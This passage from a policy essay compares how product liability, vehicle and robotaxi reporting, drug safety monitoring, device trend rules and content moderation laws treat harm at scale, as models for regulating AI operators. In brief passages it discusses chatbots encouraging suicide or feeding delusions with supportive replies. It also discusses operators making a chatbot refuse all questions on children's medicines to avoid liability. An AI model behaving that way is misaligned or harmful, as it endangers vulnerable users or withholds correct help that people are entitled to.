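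The directive also makes it easier to prove a case from one incident. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. The court must also presume a defect if the claimant shows that a defect is likely and that technical complexity makes full proof excessively difficult. The manufacturer can rebut either presumption, for example with good test records.

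EU product liability law has dropped two limits that affected harm at high volume. The 1985 directive let member states cap a producer's total liability for deaths and injuries from identical items with the same defect, as long as the cap was at least 70 million ECU, the forerunner of the euro. If one defect did €20,000 of harm to each of 10,000 people, a €70 million cap would have covered only 35% of it. The directive also excluded property damage below €500. Without these limits, compensation can rise in proportion to the number of people injured, and small property losses count too.

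The directive leaves out many of the smaller harms from AI. It covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data not used for work. It would not cover Jake Moffatt's air fare, or a false accusation that led to someone losing a job but did no medical harm. It also exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, even if millions of people use it.

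### When numbers make a hazard

American consumer law explicitly makes volume a factor in the duty to report product defects. Manufacturers, importers, distributors and retailers must immediately tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission if they have information suggesting a defect that could create a "substantial product hazard". Under the statute, the factors that can make a defect such a hazard include its pattern, the severity of the risk and "the number of defective products distributed in commerce".

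Any one of these factors can be enough. Under the Consumer Product Safety Commission's guidance, a single defective product can qualify if the possible injury is serious or likely. A few defective products ordinarily do not qualify if they could not cause serious injury and are unlikely to cause even a minor one. A minor defect can therefore become a hazard when enough products have it. This is close to a duty based on expected total harm, except that a severe enough risk triggers the duty at any volume.

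When a defect first appears, a company usually can't tell how many people it will affect or how badly, so the Commission's guidance urges companies to report if in doubt. The Commission also treats companies as knowing whatever they would have learned by investigating complaints with due care. Lange proposes a similar duty for AI developers to look for harm, but a regulator can already enforce the duty in consumer law. However, Congress wrote the statute for physical goods, and it probably doesn't cover a chatbot.

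Under the Consumer Product Safety Commission's penalty rules, the Commission considers how many defective products a company distributed when it sets a fine, and may count those that never reached a consumer. It also considers the size of the business, using measures such as employees, net worth and sales, to avoid burdening small companies unduly. A company that sells millions of toasters is seldom small, so both factors would usually support a larger fine. For a software company with forty employees and 50 million users, the number of users would support a larger fine, but the small staff would support a smaller one.

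The Commission promises not to hold a high number of recalled units against a company that recalls more than necessary out of caution. Without that promise, each extra unit recalled could look like evidence for a larger fine. An AI regulator that based penalties on the number of faulty outputs would need a similar rule, or operators would have a reason to search their logs as narrowly as possible.

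### Which vehicle makers must report

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, collects more data from high-volume manufacturers. Until 2000 it relied mainly on owner complaints and manufacturer bulletins to find defects. Congress then told it to set up early warning reporting. Large manufacturers now file quarterly reports on deaths, injuries, property damage, warranty claims, complaints and faults found by their own staff or dealers. They break the figures down by model and by component, such as brakes or air bags. Small manufacturers only have to report claims about deaths.

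NHTSA originally set the threshold at 500 vehicles a year. In 2009 it raised it to 5,000 for light vehicles and lowered it to 100 for buses, explaining its reasons in the Federal Register (2009).

For light vehicles, the small makers' reports contained too little data to be useful. NHTSA looks for unusual patterns, but small makers often reported one complaint or none about a given model and year. Suppose a fault leads one owner in 2,000 to complain each year. A company with a million of these cars on the road will receive about 500 complaints a year, while one with a thousand will receive about one every two years. By 2009 the early warning data had helped with 80 investigations of light vehicles, which led to 35 recalls of more than 18 million vehicles. None of those investigations had started with data from a maker below the new threshold.

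This does not show that the small makers' cars were safer. They accounted for about 7% of the 646 light vehicle recalls between January 2003 and January 2008. NHTSA had influenced only two of those recalls and had other information about both. The reports had cost the companies money without helping anyone find a defect. The law also forbids NHTSA from imposing undue burdens, considering the cost of reporting and the agency's ability to make meaningful use of the data.

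A high threshold can exempt most companies and still keep most of the information. Raising the threshold for trailers to 5,000 exempted 219 of roughly 280 makers, but the remaining companies made nearly 80% of the trailers and supplied 70% of the data on claims and complaints.

NHTSA lowered the reporting threshold for buses because one crash can kill many people, and because bus owners rarely complain to the agency, which left it with fewer other ways to find faults. It first proposed that every bus maker report, but a trade association objected that this would cover small limousine makers and even a company that built a single bus. NHTSA settled on a threshold of 100 buses a year, which still covered 15 of the 17 smaller makers it had identified. It estimated that reporting would cost each of them $3,500 to set up and $13,000 a year, or up to $130 per bus.

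The two thresholds are closer when measured by the number of people carried. If a bus carries 40 people and a car carries one or two, 100 buses carry 4,000 people and 5,000 cars carry 5,000 to 10,000. NHTSA considered many other factors and did not calculate the thresholds this way, but they are roughly what a rule based on N × H would produce.

The thresholds in force today vary even more. According to NHTSA's *Early Warning Reporting* page, manufacturers must file quarterly reports if they make at least 15,000 tyres a year, or at least 500 ambulances and other emergency vehicles. Child seat manufacturers must file them even if they make only one seat a year.

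Car makers also asked NHTSA to exempt small subsidiaries of large companies, such as Bentley and Rolls-Royce. NHTSA refused because Bentley shares a platform with other Volkswagen cars and Rolls-Royce shares engines with BMW, so a few complaints about a Bentley might reveal a fault in many other cars. The same reasoning applies to the 5,000 clinics in the earlier example, which all used the same model. A clinic that built its own system might reasonably report only serious injuries, since 2,000 outputs a year will rarely reveal a pattern. A clinic that uses a shared model should report much more, because someone could combine its few errors with those from the other clinics.

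### Driverless cars

By contrast, named manufacturers and operators of driverless cars must report certain crashes involving automated driving, according to the NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* page. They report each crash separately, however many cars they run. PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Wants More Data on Robotaxi Crashes* explains that a crash is reportable if the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before it and the crash had one of several outcomes, such as a death, a trip to hospital or an air bag going off.

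Without the order, NHTSA might learn little from Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent. Waymo files its recalls as an equipment maker and runs fewer than 5,000 cars, so the early warning rules alone would probably require it to report only deaths.

On 23 January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child who ran into the road near a school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo said the child had minor injuries. The company told NHTSA the same day and filed its formal report five days later. The agency opened an investigation. A single crash led to both the report and the investigation, and a single serious incident also triggers a reporting duty under Article 73 of the EU's AI Act.

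NHTSA requires less crash reporting for cars that only assist a human driver, which are far more common. Since 2025, their makers no longer have to report a crash just because the car was towed. According to Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program*, they must still report a crash if someone died or went to hospital, an air bag went off, or the car hit a pedestrian or another vulnerable road user.

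Companies tend to describe safety per mile instead. Waymo says its cars do better than comparable human drivers and greatly reduce injury crashes (Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*, 2026). A rate is the right measure for comparing a robotaxi fleet with human drivers, since a count would make any large fleet look dangerous. But if a company doubles its mileage and cuts its crash rate by 30%, it still has 40% more crashes. The effect on road safety depends on whether the extra trips replace human driving or add to it.

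Rates also take a long time to measure when the harm is rare. The United States has roughly 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. By the arithmetic used earlier for chatbot errors, a fleet would have to drive about 250 million miles without a death before anyone could be 95% confident that its death rate was lower. An average can also hide a particular fault. A self-driving car might crash far less often than a human driver and still drive past stopped school buses.

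Recalls deal with particular faults, and they treat the whole fleet as one product:

| Waymo recall | Fault | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Hitting gates and chains | 1,212 |
| December 2025 | Passing stopped school buses | 3,067 |
| May 2026 | Driving into floodwater | 3,791 |
| June 2026 | Entering freeway construction zones | 3,871 |
| November 2026 (two recalls) | Entering closed freeway lanes, misreading police hand signals | 4,488 |

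The November figure, from *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), was the company's entire driverless fleet. Recall forms include a field for the percentage of the vehicles that have the defect. Waymo entered 100% both in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), which covers the gates and chains, and in the NHTSA report on school buses.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) traces the flood recall to 20 April, when an empty Waymo on a road with a 40 mph speed limit detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down, but kept going. Although the report mentions no other incident, Waymo listed all 3,791 cars as defective because any of them could have done the same. A design defect is shared by every unit of a product, which supports treating a chatbot's wrong answer as evidence about every copy of the model.

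On the day of the incident, Waymo restricted where and when all the cars could drive. In an ordinary recall, the manufacturer has to write to owners and wait for them to visit a dealer, and many never do. Correcting software is a one-time precaution that costs about the same for 40 cars as for 4,000, so the operator of a small fleet has little excuse for delaying it. But that operator takes longer to discover that a correction is needed. A company with 38 cars instead of 3,791 would wait about 100 times as long, on average, for its first incident if each car encountered floods equally often.

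Shared software also makes failures cluster. The Washington Times (2026) reported that Waymo cars drove into freeway construction zones in the Phoenix area five times on 19 April, and that seven cars drove between lane-closure cones in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May. A hundred human taxi drivers might each misread cones occasionally, but they would be unlikely to do it at the same time.

The June recall did not end the problem. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, reports at least eight more incidents between 1 October and 6 November, when Waymo updated its software. A few days later, three more cars entered lanes closed off by cones. California then barred Waymo from the state's freeways, and the company stopped using freeways nationwide. The regulator acted because the fault kept recurring, although Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from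 the closed lanes.

A software update can reach every car at once and still not fix the problem. Waymo changed its software in late 2025 to stop its cars passing school buses, but Claims Journal reports that most of the known violations happened after the company said it had deployed the update. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry covering nearly 3,000 cars to determine whether the update had failed.

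## What drug safety monitoring does with volume

A drug can pass all its trials and still have serious side effects that nobody has seen, because far fewer people take part in trials than take the drug afterwards. Suppose a reaction affects one patient in 10,000. A trial that gives the drug to 3,000 people has only a 26% chance of producing at least one case, and the doctors might attribute that case to chance. Once a million people take the drug, about 100 of them will have the reaction.

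The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explained in its 1985 *New Drug and Antibiotic Regulations* that drugs need monitoring after approval because wider and longer use offers the first opportunity to learn about rare, delayed and long-term effects. High volume increases the harm from a bad drug but also makes that harm easier to find. An AI operator with a billion outputs could likewise find faults that no test before release would have revealed, if it looked for them.

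### When one case is enough

Under the FDA's rule for drug trials, 21 CFR 312.32, one bad result can trigger a duty to report. According to eCFR's *IND safety reporting*, the current online text, the sponsor (the company or institution responsible for the trial) has 15 days to report any suspected reaction that is both serious and unexpected, or seven days if the reaction is fatal or life-threatening. A reaction is serious if, for example, it puts someone in hospital, and unexpected if the sponsor's safety information for the drug doesn't already list it.

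Sponsors should report an event only if there is evidence that the drug caused it. What counts as evidence depends on the type of event:

| Type of event | Evidence needed | Drug example | AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncommon, and strongly linked to drugs | One case | Stevens-Johnson syndrome, a severe skin reaction | A court filing that cites invented cases |
| Not usually linked to drugs, but rare in these patients | One or more cases | A torn tendon | Healthy users who poison themselves with the same salt substitute |
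| Common in these patients anyway | A higher rate in a pooled comparison | Heart attacks in older people | Suicides among a chatbot's users |

One case of Stevens-Johnson syndrome is enough to suspect the drug, whether the trial has 30 patients or 30,000. One torn tendon may also be enough if other evidence implicates the drug, such as the problem returning when the patient takes it again, but sponsors often need a second case.

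A sponsor can learn almost nothing about a drug from a single heart attack in a 75-year-old who takes it. But if 1,000 older patients on the drug have 35 heart attacks and 1,000 on a placebo have 20, the sponsor has good reason to report the difference, because chance alone would produce an excess that large on the drug only about 2% of the time. The FDA's 2021 draft guidance, *Sponsor Responsibilities*, distinguished "expected" reactions, which the sponsor already thinks the drug causes, from "anticipated" events, which patients are likely to have without it. Heart attacks in older people are anticipated, but they are expected only if the sponsor already thinks the drug causes them.

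In its final guidance, the FDA (2025) revised the methods for pooled comparisons so that sponsors would less often have to reveal who was taking the drug. It also added advice for small programmes and rare diseases, which have few cases to pool. A small AI operator would also have few cases to pool.

The AI examples in the table are only analogies, since the rule covers drugs. Lawyers rarely invent cases, while language models are known for it, so one filing full of invented cases is strong evidence that an AI system helped write it. If two healthy people in different cities poisoned themselves with the same salt substitute after asking the same chatbot, the operator should report both cases, even if it would have dismissed either one alone.

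Suicide belongs in the last row because people die by suicide whether or not they use a chatbot. The worldwide rate is about 9 deaths per 100,000 people a year. At that rate, about 81,000 of a chatbot's 900 million users would die by suicide each year even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone. If it raised the rate by 5%, about 4,000 more would die each year, and an investigator who examined the deaths one at a time could easily miss the increase.

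AI operators have one advantage over drug companies, which is that a chatbot usually leaves a transcript, while a pill leaves no record of how it affected the patient. A single transcript that shows a chatbot encouraging someone to die should be enough for a report. A harmless-looking transcript proves less, because the damage may come from months of replies that each look supportive, as in Lange's example of the delusional user.

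For the remaining deaths, the operator would need a comparison group. It could create one by releasing an update to a tenth of its users first, but it would still have to find out what happened to them, which its logs rarely show.

Regulators disagree about how much sponsors should filter out. In *A Better Safety Reporting Process for Regulatory Authorities Worldwide*, Greg Ball argues for the American approach, in which the sponsor decides whether the drug may have caused an event before reporting it. European regulators prefer to receive every individual case that either the sponsor or the trial doctor suspects, because they worry that a sponsor might miss a pattern. Ball replies that one case, or a small number, seldom shows whether a drug was responsible.

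The American approach looks more practical for a chatbot. By Hilbert's figures, 2 million messages a week show signs of psychosis or mania, more than any regulator could investigate individually. But letting the operator decide what to report has a weakness, as a 1993 trial showed.

### Five deaths in a trial of fifteen

In that trial, 15 people with chronic hepatitis B took an experimental drug called fialuridine, or FIAU. Several suffered severe liver damage, and five died. An FDA task force then reviewed earlier trials of FIAU and a closely related drug from another sponsor, and found multiple warning signs.

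According to FDA's *Adverse Experience Reporting Requirements for Human Drug and Licensed Biological Products* (1994), sponsors and doctors had found a plausible explanation for each adverse event in patients given FIAU, such as another medicine or the patient's existing illness. Nobody had looked at the events together and considered whether FIAU might have caused them. Some patients had also fallen ill weeks or months after their last dose, when doctors were no longer following them closely enough to notice.

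The FDA proposed that sponsors estimate before a trial how many deaths and serious events the patients' illnesses would cause. If more occurred, the sponsor would have to presume that the drug was responsible and report them. Twice a year, sponsors would also assume that the drug had caused the serious events so far, then try to disprove it. The agency recommended including at least one analyst who had taken no part in the trial. The present rule, from 2010, is less strict but still requires sponsors to report a higher rate when a pooled comparison shows one.

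An AI operator could explain away incidents in much the same way, saying that one user was already ill and another ignored a warning. Each explanation might be reasonable, yet there could still be too many incidents for all of them to be right. An operator that had written down how many incidents it expected before launch would find it harder to overlook the excess, and a small operator could do this almost as easily as a large one.

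The FIAU case also shows why a small trial shouldn't be judged only on its own data. The warnings came from several trials and more than one sponsor. Warnings about a shared AI model would be similarly scattered among the 500 companies that supplied the clinics in the earlier example.

### Reporting a rise in known reactions

The FDA's 1985 regulations also covered serious reactions already on a drug's label. If one became significantly more frequent, the company had 15 working days to report the increase. A popular drug will produce more reports simply because more people take it, so the FDA said companies should account for use, measured for example by total prescriptions. The agency later required a report if the number of reactions, adjusted for use, was at least double the previous period's.

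The purpose was to catch changes in how doctors used a drug, such as giving it at higher doses or to sicker patients. AI operators have a similar problem, since people may start asking a homework chatbot about their medicines.

The FDA abolished the requirement in 1997. In *Postmarketing Expedited Adverse Experience Reporting for Human Drug and Licensed Biological Products* (1997), it explained that these reports had rarely led to regulatory action, and that when they did, other reports could have revealed the same problem. It also wanted to align its rules with international practice.

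The agency's other reason was that the rates were unreliable. A rate divides reports of harm by exposure, the amount the drug is used. Companies had to estimate how many people had taken a drug from how much they had made or sold, but patients might take it months later. For example, a company might ship 2 million packs in the first half of the year and 1 million in the second because wholesalers stocked up early. If patients took 1.5 million packs in each half, and the company received 60 reports of liver damage each time, its estimated rate would rise from 30 to 60 reports per million packs. The company would have to report a doubling, although nothing had changed for patients.

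The doubling test also worked badly for both rarely and widely used drugs. If a rarely used drug averages one report per period, the number will at least double from one period to the next about 10% of the time by chance, even leaving out rises from zero. Reports about a widely used drug could rise from 1,000 to 1,900 with no change in use and still not meet the test, though an increase that large would almost certainly reflect a real change, either in the harm or in how often people reported it.

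All five comments the FDA received, from industry and the public, supported abolishing the requirement. Companies still had to report serious reactions that weren't on the label and discuss trends in their regular safety reports. An AI regulator that abolished a similar requirement might have no other reports to rely on.

### What AI logs would fix

An operator that runs its own model can count its outputs exactly, and users generally read an answer within seconds, so sales estimates and wholesalers' stocks would not be a problem. The FDA's own rules suggest that knowing the amount of use matters. Since 2010 it has required trial sponsors to report any clinically important increase in the rate of a known serious reaction, a duty much like the one it abolished for marketed drugs. Trial sponsors know how many people took the drug because the sponsors gave it out themselves.

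For the count to be useful, however, the operator would have to separate outputs by subject, just as drug companies report different strengths of a medicine separately. Suppose a chatbot gives a billion answers a month, of which a million are about children's medicines and 200 of those contain a dangerous dose. That is one dangerous answer in 5 million overall, but one in 5,000 among answers about children's medicines. If more cover letters and recipes doubled the total, the overall rate would halve while parents faced the same risk.

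Logs also don't help if the developer lets people download the model and run it themselves. The developer may know the number of downloads, but one copy could produce ten outputs and another 10 million. The developer would know even less about use than a drug company does from its sales.

Finding the harm is the harder problem. *Why are there deadly drugs?* cites a review of 37 studies from 12 countries in which a median of 94% of adverse reactions went unreported. Even life-threatening reactions often go unreported. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* describes a Canadian study of 674 episodes of one such reaction, toxic epidermal necrolysis, in which the skin peels off. Only about 27 of them (4%) were reported to the national monitoring programme.

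The proportion of drug reactions that people report changes over time, so an operator can't estimate the true number by multiplying the reports by a fixed factor. If patients reported 6% of reactions one year and 12% the next, perhaps after a television documentary, reports would double without any change in the drug. According to *Why are there deadly drugs?*, the number of serious reactions reported to the FDA rose 2.6-fold between 1998 and 2005, four times as fast as the number of outpatient prescriptions. The rise may reflect more harmful drugs, a greater willingness among doctors to report reactions, or both.

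People harmed by AI are probably no better at reporting it than people harmed by drugs. A parent may never learn that a chatbot gave the wrong dose, and job applicants usually don't know when a hiring system has rejected them unfairly. The operator can look for errors by checking a sample of its logs, though finding rare ones may take a very large sample. It could then estimate how many wrong doses the chatbot gave, but not how many children took them. AI logs therefore remove the FDA's objection about exposure and make errors easier to count, but much of the uncertainty about injuries remains.

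### Reports at fixed intervals

Drug companies now report most known reactions periodically, which gives reviewers time to interpret the figures. In the format the FDA proposed in 1994, based on an international standard, a company estimates how many patients took the drug and explains its method. A rough estimate matters less here than it did in the 15-day reports, because reviewers can consider whether wholesalers stocked up before deciding that anything is wrong.

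The European Medicines Agency (EMA) describes the European system in *Periodic safety update reports (PSURs)*. Each report weighs the drug's benefits and risks using new and older evidence. On the standard schedule, companies report every six months at first, then every year and finally every three years. The FDA set a similar schedule in 1985, with quarterly reports for three years and annual reports after that, because it had found that the most important problems were usually discovered in the first three years.

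Both schedules depend on time rather than volume, so some reports are far more informative than others. If a reaction affects one patient in 100,000, a drug with 5 million patients in its first six months should produce about 50 cases before the first report. A drug for a rare disease, with 20,000 patients a year, should produce one case every five years, so the company could easily move to reporting every three years before seeing a case.

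European regulators can override the standard schedule. The EMA's legally binding list, updated every month, sets how often safety reports are due for each active substance. Regulators choose the frequency according to risk, giving priority to information that could affect public health and to new products they know little about. Heavy use can influence this decision, but the standard schedule has no threshold based on the number of patients.

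A schedule based on time would need adjusting for AI, because a company that replaces its model every six months never has much experience with the one it is running. The FDA's 1985 regulations allowed the agency to require quarterly reports again after approving a major change, such as a new use for a drug. An AI regulator could similarly restart the schedule with each new model.

The EMA also pools evidence from different companies by assessing medicines with the same active substance together, even if the companies sell them in different countries. Makers of generic drugs, which are copies of existing medicines, usually don't have to file periodic reports unless regulators ask for them.

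This would suit the 5,000 clinics that share a model. A regulator could assess the model as if it were the active substance, with the developer writing the main report and the clinics passing on their incidents. Small clinics would have little paperwork, and the regulator could still spot the drug-name error. The comparison is imperfect because two clinics can give the same model different instructions and documents, while two generic tablets contain the same active substance.

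### Finding a signal without counting users

Drug regulators can also look for problems without knowing how many people took a drug. In drug safety, a signal is information that suggests a possible new risk and justifies investigation. One common way to find signals compares the kinds of reaction that people report for different drugs:

Proportional reporting ratio = share of this drug's reports that mention the reaction ÷ share of all other drugs' reports that mention it

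If 20 of the 400 reports about a drug mention liver failure, its share is 5%. If 1,000 of the 100,000 reports about all other drugs mention it, their share is 1%, and the ratio of the two shares is five. The calculation doesn't use the number of patients. Under-reporting cancels out if every kind of reaction goes unreported at the same rate.

Investigators treat a high ratio as a reason to look more closely, because a ratio of five does not mean that the drug makes liver failure five times as likely. Liver failure can also make up a large share of a drug's reports if the drug has very few other side effects, or if publicity leads more people to report it.

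An AI regulator could use complaints to compare chatbots in this way. If 5% of complaints about one chatbot concerned medicine doses, against 1% for the others, the regulator would have a reason to investigate, even if the companies refused to publish their volumes or counted outputs differently. It would need to collect the complaints in one database and sort them into consistent categories.

The method works poorly for correlated failures. If all the chatbots used the same model and made the same dosing mistake, each would have a similar share of complaints about doses, so the ratio would be close to one however many children got the wrong dose.

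### Trends in medical devices

European law still requires manufacturers of medical devices to report rising rates of incidents, and this duty can apply to AI directly because some AI systems are medical devices. Article 88 of *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017) covers statistically significant increases in the frequency or severity of non-serious incidents or expected side effects. Manufacturers must report an increase only if it could significantly affect the balance of benefits and risks and create risks that are unacceptable given the device's benefits. They compare the incidents with the expected frequency given in the device's documentation.

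A test of statistical significance becomes more sensitive as volume grows. The table assumes one expected incident in 10,000 uses and a test that would raise a false alarm no more than 5% of the time:

| Uses in the period | Expected incidents | Incidents needed for a significant increase | Size of increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | 4 | 9 | 125% |
| 1 million | 100 | 118 | 18% |
| 100 million | 10,000 | about 10,165 | 1.7% |

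The small manufacturer doesn't have to report until its incidents have more than doubled, while the large one meets the statistical test for reporting after a rise of less than 2%. The large manufacturer therefore has to watch its incidents more closely under the same rule, and there is no volume threshold that a company could stay just below to avoid it. The rule also avoids the main fault of the FDA's doubling test, under which one extra report about a rare drug counted for more than 900 about a common one.

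At 100 million uses, though, almost any change will be statistically significant, including a harmless one. Whether a manufacturer must report a trend then depends mostly on the requirement about benefits and risks, which involves far more judgement than the statistics. Manufacturers also choose the statistical method and the observation period, and set them out in their monitoring plans. A manufacturer could choose periods so short that each contains too few incidents to show a trend. The authorities can assess a trend report themselves and order the manufacturer to act, but they may not know about a trend that the manufacturer never reported.

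Article 88 covers a gap in the AI Act's incident rules. Article 73 of the Act applies only to serious incidents, so it might never require a provider to report a rising number of minor mistakes. A transcription system that misspelled 2% of patients' names in January and 6% in June could cause a great deal of confusion before it seriously injured anyone.

The EU may soon relax other parts of its device law. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed simplifying the law and amending the AI Act's list of product laws (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). The proposal would give manufacturers 30 days instead of 15 to report serious incidents that did not involve a death, a serious deterioration in health or a threat to public health, according to Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic* (2025). The Council was still preparing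 its position in November 2026, according to BILL's *Simplifying and reducing the burden of the rules on medical devices*.

The proposal would also make periodic safety reports less frequent. Manufacturers of higher-risk devices would update theirs after the first year and then every two years, or sooner if there was a significant change. Two years may be reasonable for an artificial hip, but if a developer retrains diagnostic software every few months, how often it must update its report would depend largely on whether regulators treat each new version as a significant change.

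## What content moderation law does with volume

The largest social networks make millions of decisions a day about what users may post, and software makes most of them. Content moderation laws, which govern these decisions, take two approaches. Notice-and-takedown laws regulate how a company handles an individual item after someone complains about it. System laws regulate the procedures a company uses for all items, and usually impose more requirements on companies with more users.

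### One complaint at a time

In the United States, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 protects websites from paying damages when their users post pirated films or songs. To keep this protection, a site must remove the material promptly once the copyright owner sends a valid notice. If the user formally objects, the site must generally restore the material within 10 to 14 business days, unless the owner sues. The site doesn't have to search for pirated material, and its duty to respond to a notice is the same whether it hosts a hundred videos or a billion.

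Germany's Network Enforcement Act, or NetzDG, set deadlines for removing illegal posts such as threats and incitement to hatred. From 2018, social networks had to remove manifestly illegal posts within 24 hours of a complaint, and most other illegal posts within seven days. They risked fines of up to €50 million for failing to handle complaints properly, but not for removing legal posts. The act applied only to networks with more than 2 million registered users in Germany. The duty therefore depended on volume, measured by registered users, but each complaint had its own deadline.

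Both laws give companies a reason to remove too much. Suppose a platform earns 10 cents from a post and would have to pay $1,000 for leaving up an illegal one after a complaint. If the post has a 1% chance of being illegal, leaving it up costs the platform $10 on average, so the platform would do better to remove it, even though 99 out of 100 such posts are legal. On these figures, it would save money by removing anything with more than about a one-in-10,000 chance of being illegal. Paying a lawyer to look at the post first would cost far more than 10 cents. This incentive doesn't depend on the number of posts, so it is the same for small and large platforms.

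Many complaints are also unreliable. In *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016), Jennifer Urban, Joe Karaganis and Brianna Schofield examined a random sample from 108 million copyright removal requests, nearly all of them sent to Google's search engine, and found that almost 30% were of questionable validity. The evidence from Germany is less clear. Platforms rejected most of the complaints they received under NetzDG, which doesn't suggest that fear of fines made them remove whatever was reported. But they also removed many posts under their own rules, and nobody knows how many of those removals the threat of fines encouraged.

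An AI operator could respond to liability in the same way, by refusing to answer. If it had to pay for every wrong paracetamol dose its chatbot gave but never for an unhelpful refusal, it might stop the chatbot from discussing children's medicines at all. Parents who would have received correct advice would get none, and few of them could sue.

### Error rates instead of posts

The law professor Evelyn Douek argues in *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (2022) that lawyers wrongly imagine content moderation as a kind of court, in which a platform applies a rule to a post and the user may appeal. Platforms also affect speech by ranking posts, labelling them and designing the share buttons. They decide how many moderators to hire and how confident the software must be before it removes something, and those decisions affect millions of future posts.

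Mistakes are inevitable at this scale, so Douek wants the law to focus on how many mistakes a platform makes, what kind they are, and who suffers from them. Correcting one wrong removal doesn't change the process that produced it. Douek's proposals include separating the staff who enforce the rules from those responsible for growth and government relations, keeping records of how the company makes its decisions, and publishing annual plans that outsiders can compare with what the company does.

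The distribution of errors can matter as much as their number. Suppose a filter wrongly removes 0.5% of 9.5 million legal posts in German and 10% of 500,000 legal posts in Turkish. The overall error rate is just under 1%, but a legal post in Turkish is 20 times as likely to be removed as one in German.

A stricter filter leaves up fewer illegal posts but removes more legal ones. A court ruling on a single post sees only one side of this trade-off, as does a tribunal ruling on a single chatbot answer. Hilbert's comparison of a language model to a many-sided die leads to much the same conclusion as Douek's argument.

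One objection is that people are entitled to more than a low average error rate. A baker who loses her account in December because the software mistook her for a scammer may lose a month's orders. A wrongful suspension rate of only one account in 10,000 does not help her, and a regulator satisfied with that rate would have no reason to look at her case. Her complaint resembles the individual claim that supports a duty for each output.

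Audits can also turn into paperwork. The legal scholar Ari Waldman has described how companies met American privacy laws with policies, checklists and training records that did little for anyone's privacy. A platform could similarly write a long risk assessment and hire an auditor to confirm that it exists, without changing its practices. Takedown laws are easier to enforce in this respect, because anyone can see whether a particular post is still there.

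### Two layers of European law

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which replaced most of NetzDG in 2024, uses both approaches:

| Duty under the DSA | Who has it | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Act on notices of illegal content, and give reasons for removals | Hosting services of any size | Single items |
| Offer a free internal appeal, and cooperate with outside dispute bodies | Online platforms, except most small companies | Single decisions |
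| Assess and reduce risks, pay for a yearly audit, give researchers data, publish a library of advertisements | Designated platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | The whole service |

The baker could therefore appeal to the platform, which is not allowed to leave the decision entirely to software. If she lost, she could go to a certified outside body, whose decision would not bind the platform, or to court. These rights are the same whether the platform has 500,000 users or 500 million. The platform doesn't have to pay someone to look at every post, so the cost of human review depends on how many people appeal.

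*Amazon EU Sàrl v European Commission* (2025), a judgment of the General Court of the European Union, quotes the DSA's preamble on why the remaining duties depend on size. The threshold of 45 million users is about 10% of the EU's population, and the legislators thought a service with this reach could have a disproportionate impact on society. They wanted the largest companies' duties to be "proportionate to their societal impact".

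The judgment gives another reason for having both layers. A platform is generally not liable for illegal material its users post without its knowledge, and the DSA imposes no general duty to look for it. A large platform could therefore spread illegal material widely without being liable for any of it. The system duties require the platform to consider how its design contributes to the spread.

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 requires every regulated service on which users can see each other's content to assess and manage the risk of illegal content and to have a complaints procedure, according to the High Court of Justice's *Wikimedia Foundation v Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2025). The DSA, by contrast, requires a risk assessment only from the largest services. The Online Safety Act gives extra duties to three categories of service, with the most for Category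 1. The extra duties include letting adults filter out users who have not verified their identity, protecting people from fraudulent advertisements and publishing an annual transparency report.

The British approach makes more sense for AI. A small companion app can drive a lonely teenager to despair as easily as a large one can, so its operator should at least have to consider that risk. An audit that costs hundreds of thousands of euros is harder to justify for an app with 500 users.

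### What the system duties have produced

In December 2025, the European Commission imposed the first fine under the DSA, €120 million on the social network X. It found three breaches, none of which depended on whether posts on the site were legal: X's blue tick misled people about which accounts X had verified, its library of advertisements was inadequate, and X obstructed researchers who wanted its public data.

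An earlier case concerned an app that TikTok launched in France and Spain in 2024. The app gave people points for watching videos, which they could exchange for rewards such as vouchers. The Commission opened proceedings because TikTok had not assessed the risks beforehand, particularly the risk of addiction in children. A moderator who checked the videos one by one might have found nothing wrong with them. TikTok withdrew the rewards programme and made a binding commitment not to bring it back in the EU.

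The DSA also requires platforms to send the reasons for each removal or other restriction to a public database. In *The DSA's Transparency Database*, Amaury Trujillo, Tiziano Fagni and Stefano Cresci analysed the database's first 100 days, during which the eight largest social networks submitted 353 million records, or about 41 a second. They found that much of the data was inconsistent and that X's records had the most inconsistencies.

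Even perfect records would not show how often platforms make mistakes. The database contains decisions to restrict content, so an illegal post that a platform wrongly left up doesn't appear in it. Appeal results are not a much better measure. Suppose a platform removes a million posts, users appeal 20,000 of the removals, and the platform reverses 6,000. It has admitted to mistakes in 0.6% of its removals, but the true figure could be far higher, because most people never appeal.

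An auditor could learn more from a small random sample. If 50 of 1,000 randomly chosen removals were wrong, the true error rate would probably be between about 4% and 6.5%, whether the platform had removed a million posts or a billion. Such an audit costs about the same for a platform of any size, which is a good reason to require it of large platforms first. But a sample of 1,000 would almost certainly miss errors as rare as one in a million.

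Less information is available from Britain, where the regulator, Ofcom, said in *Update on online safety implementation plans* (2025) that services in the three categories would have to publish their first transparency reports by summer 2027.

### Who counts as a user

The DSA's threshold looks simple, but companies have challenged both the way the Commission counts users and the decision to count them at all.

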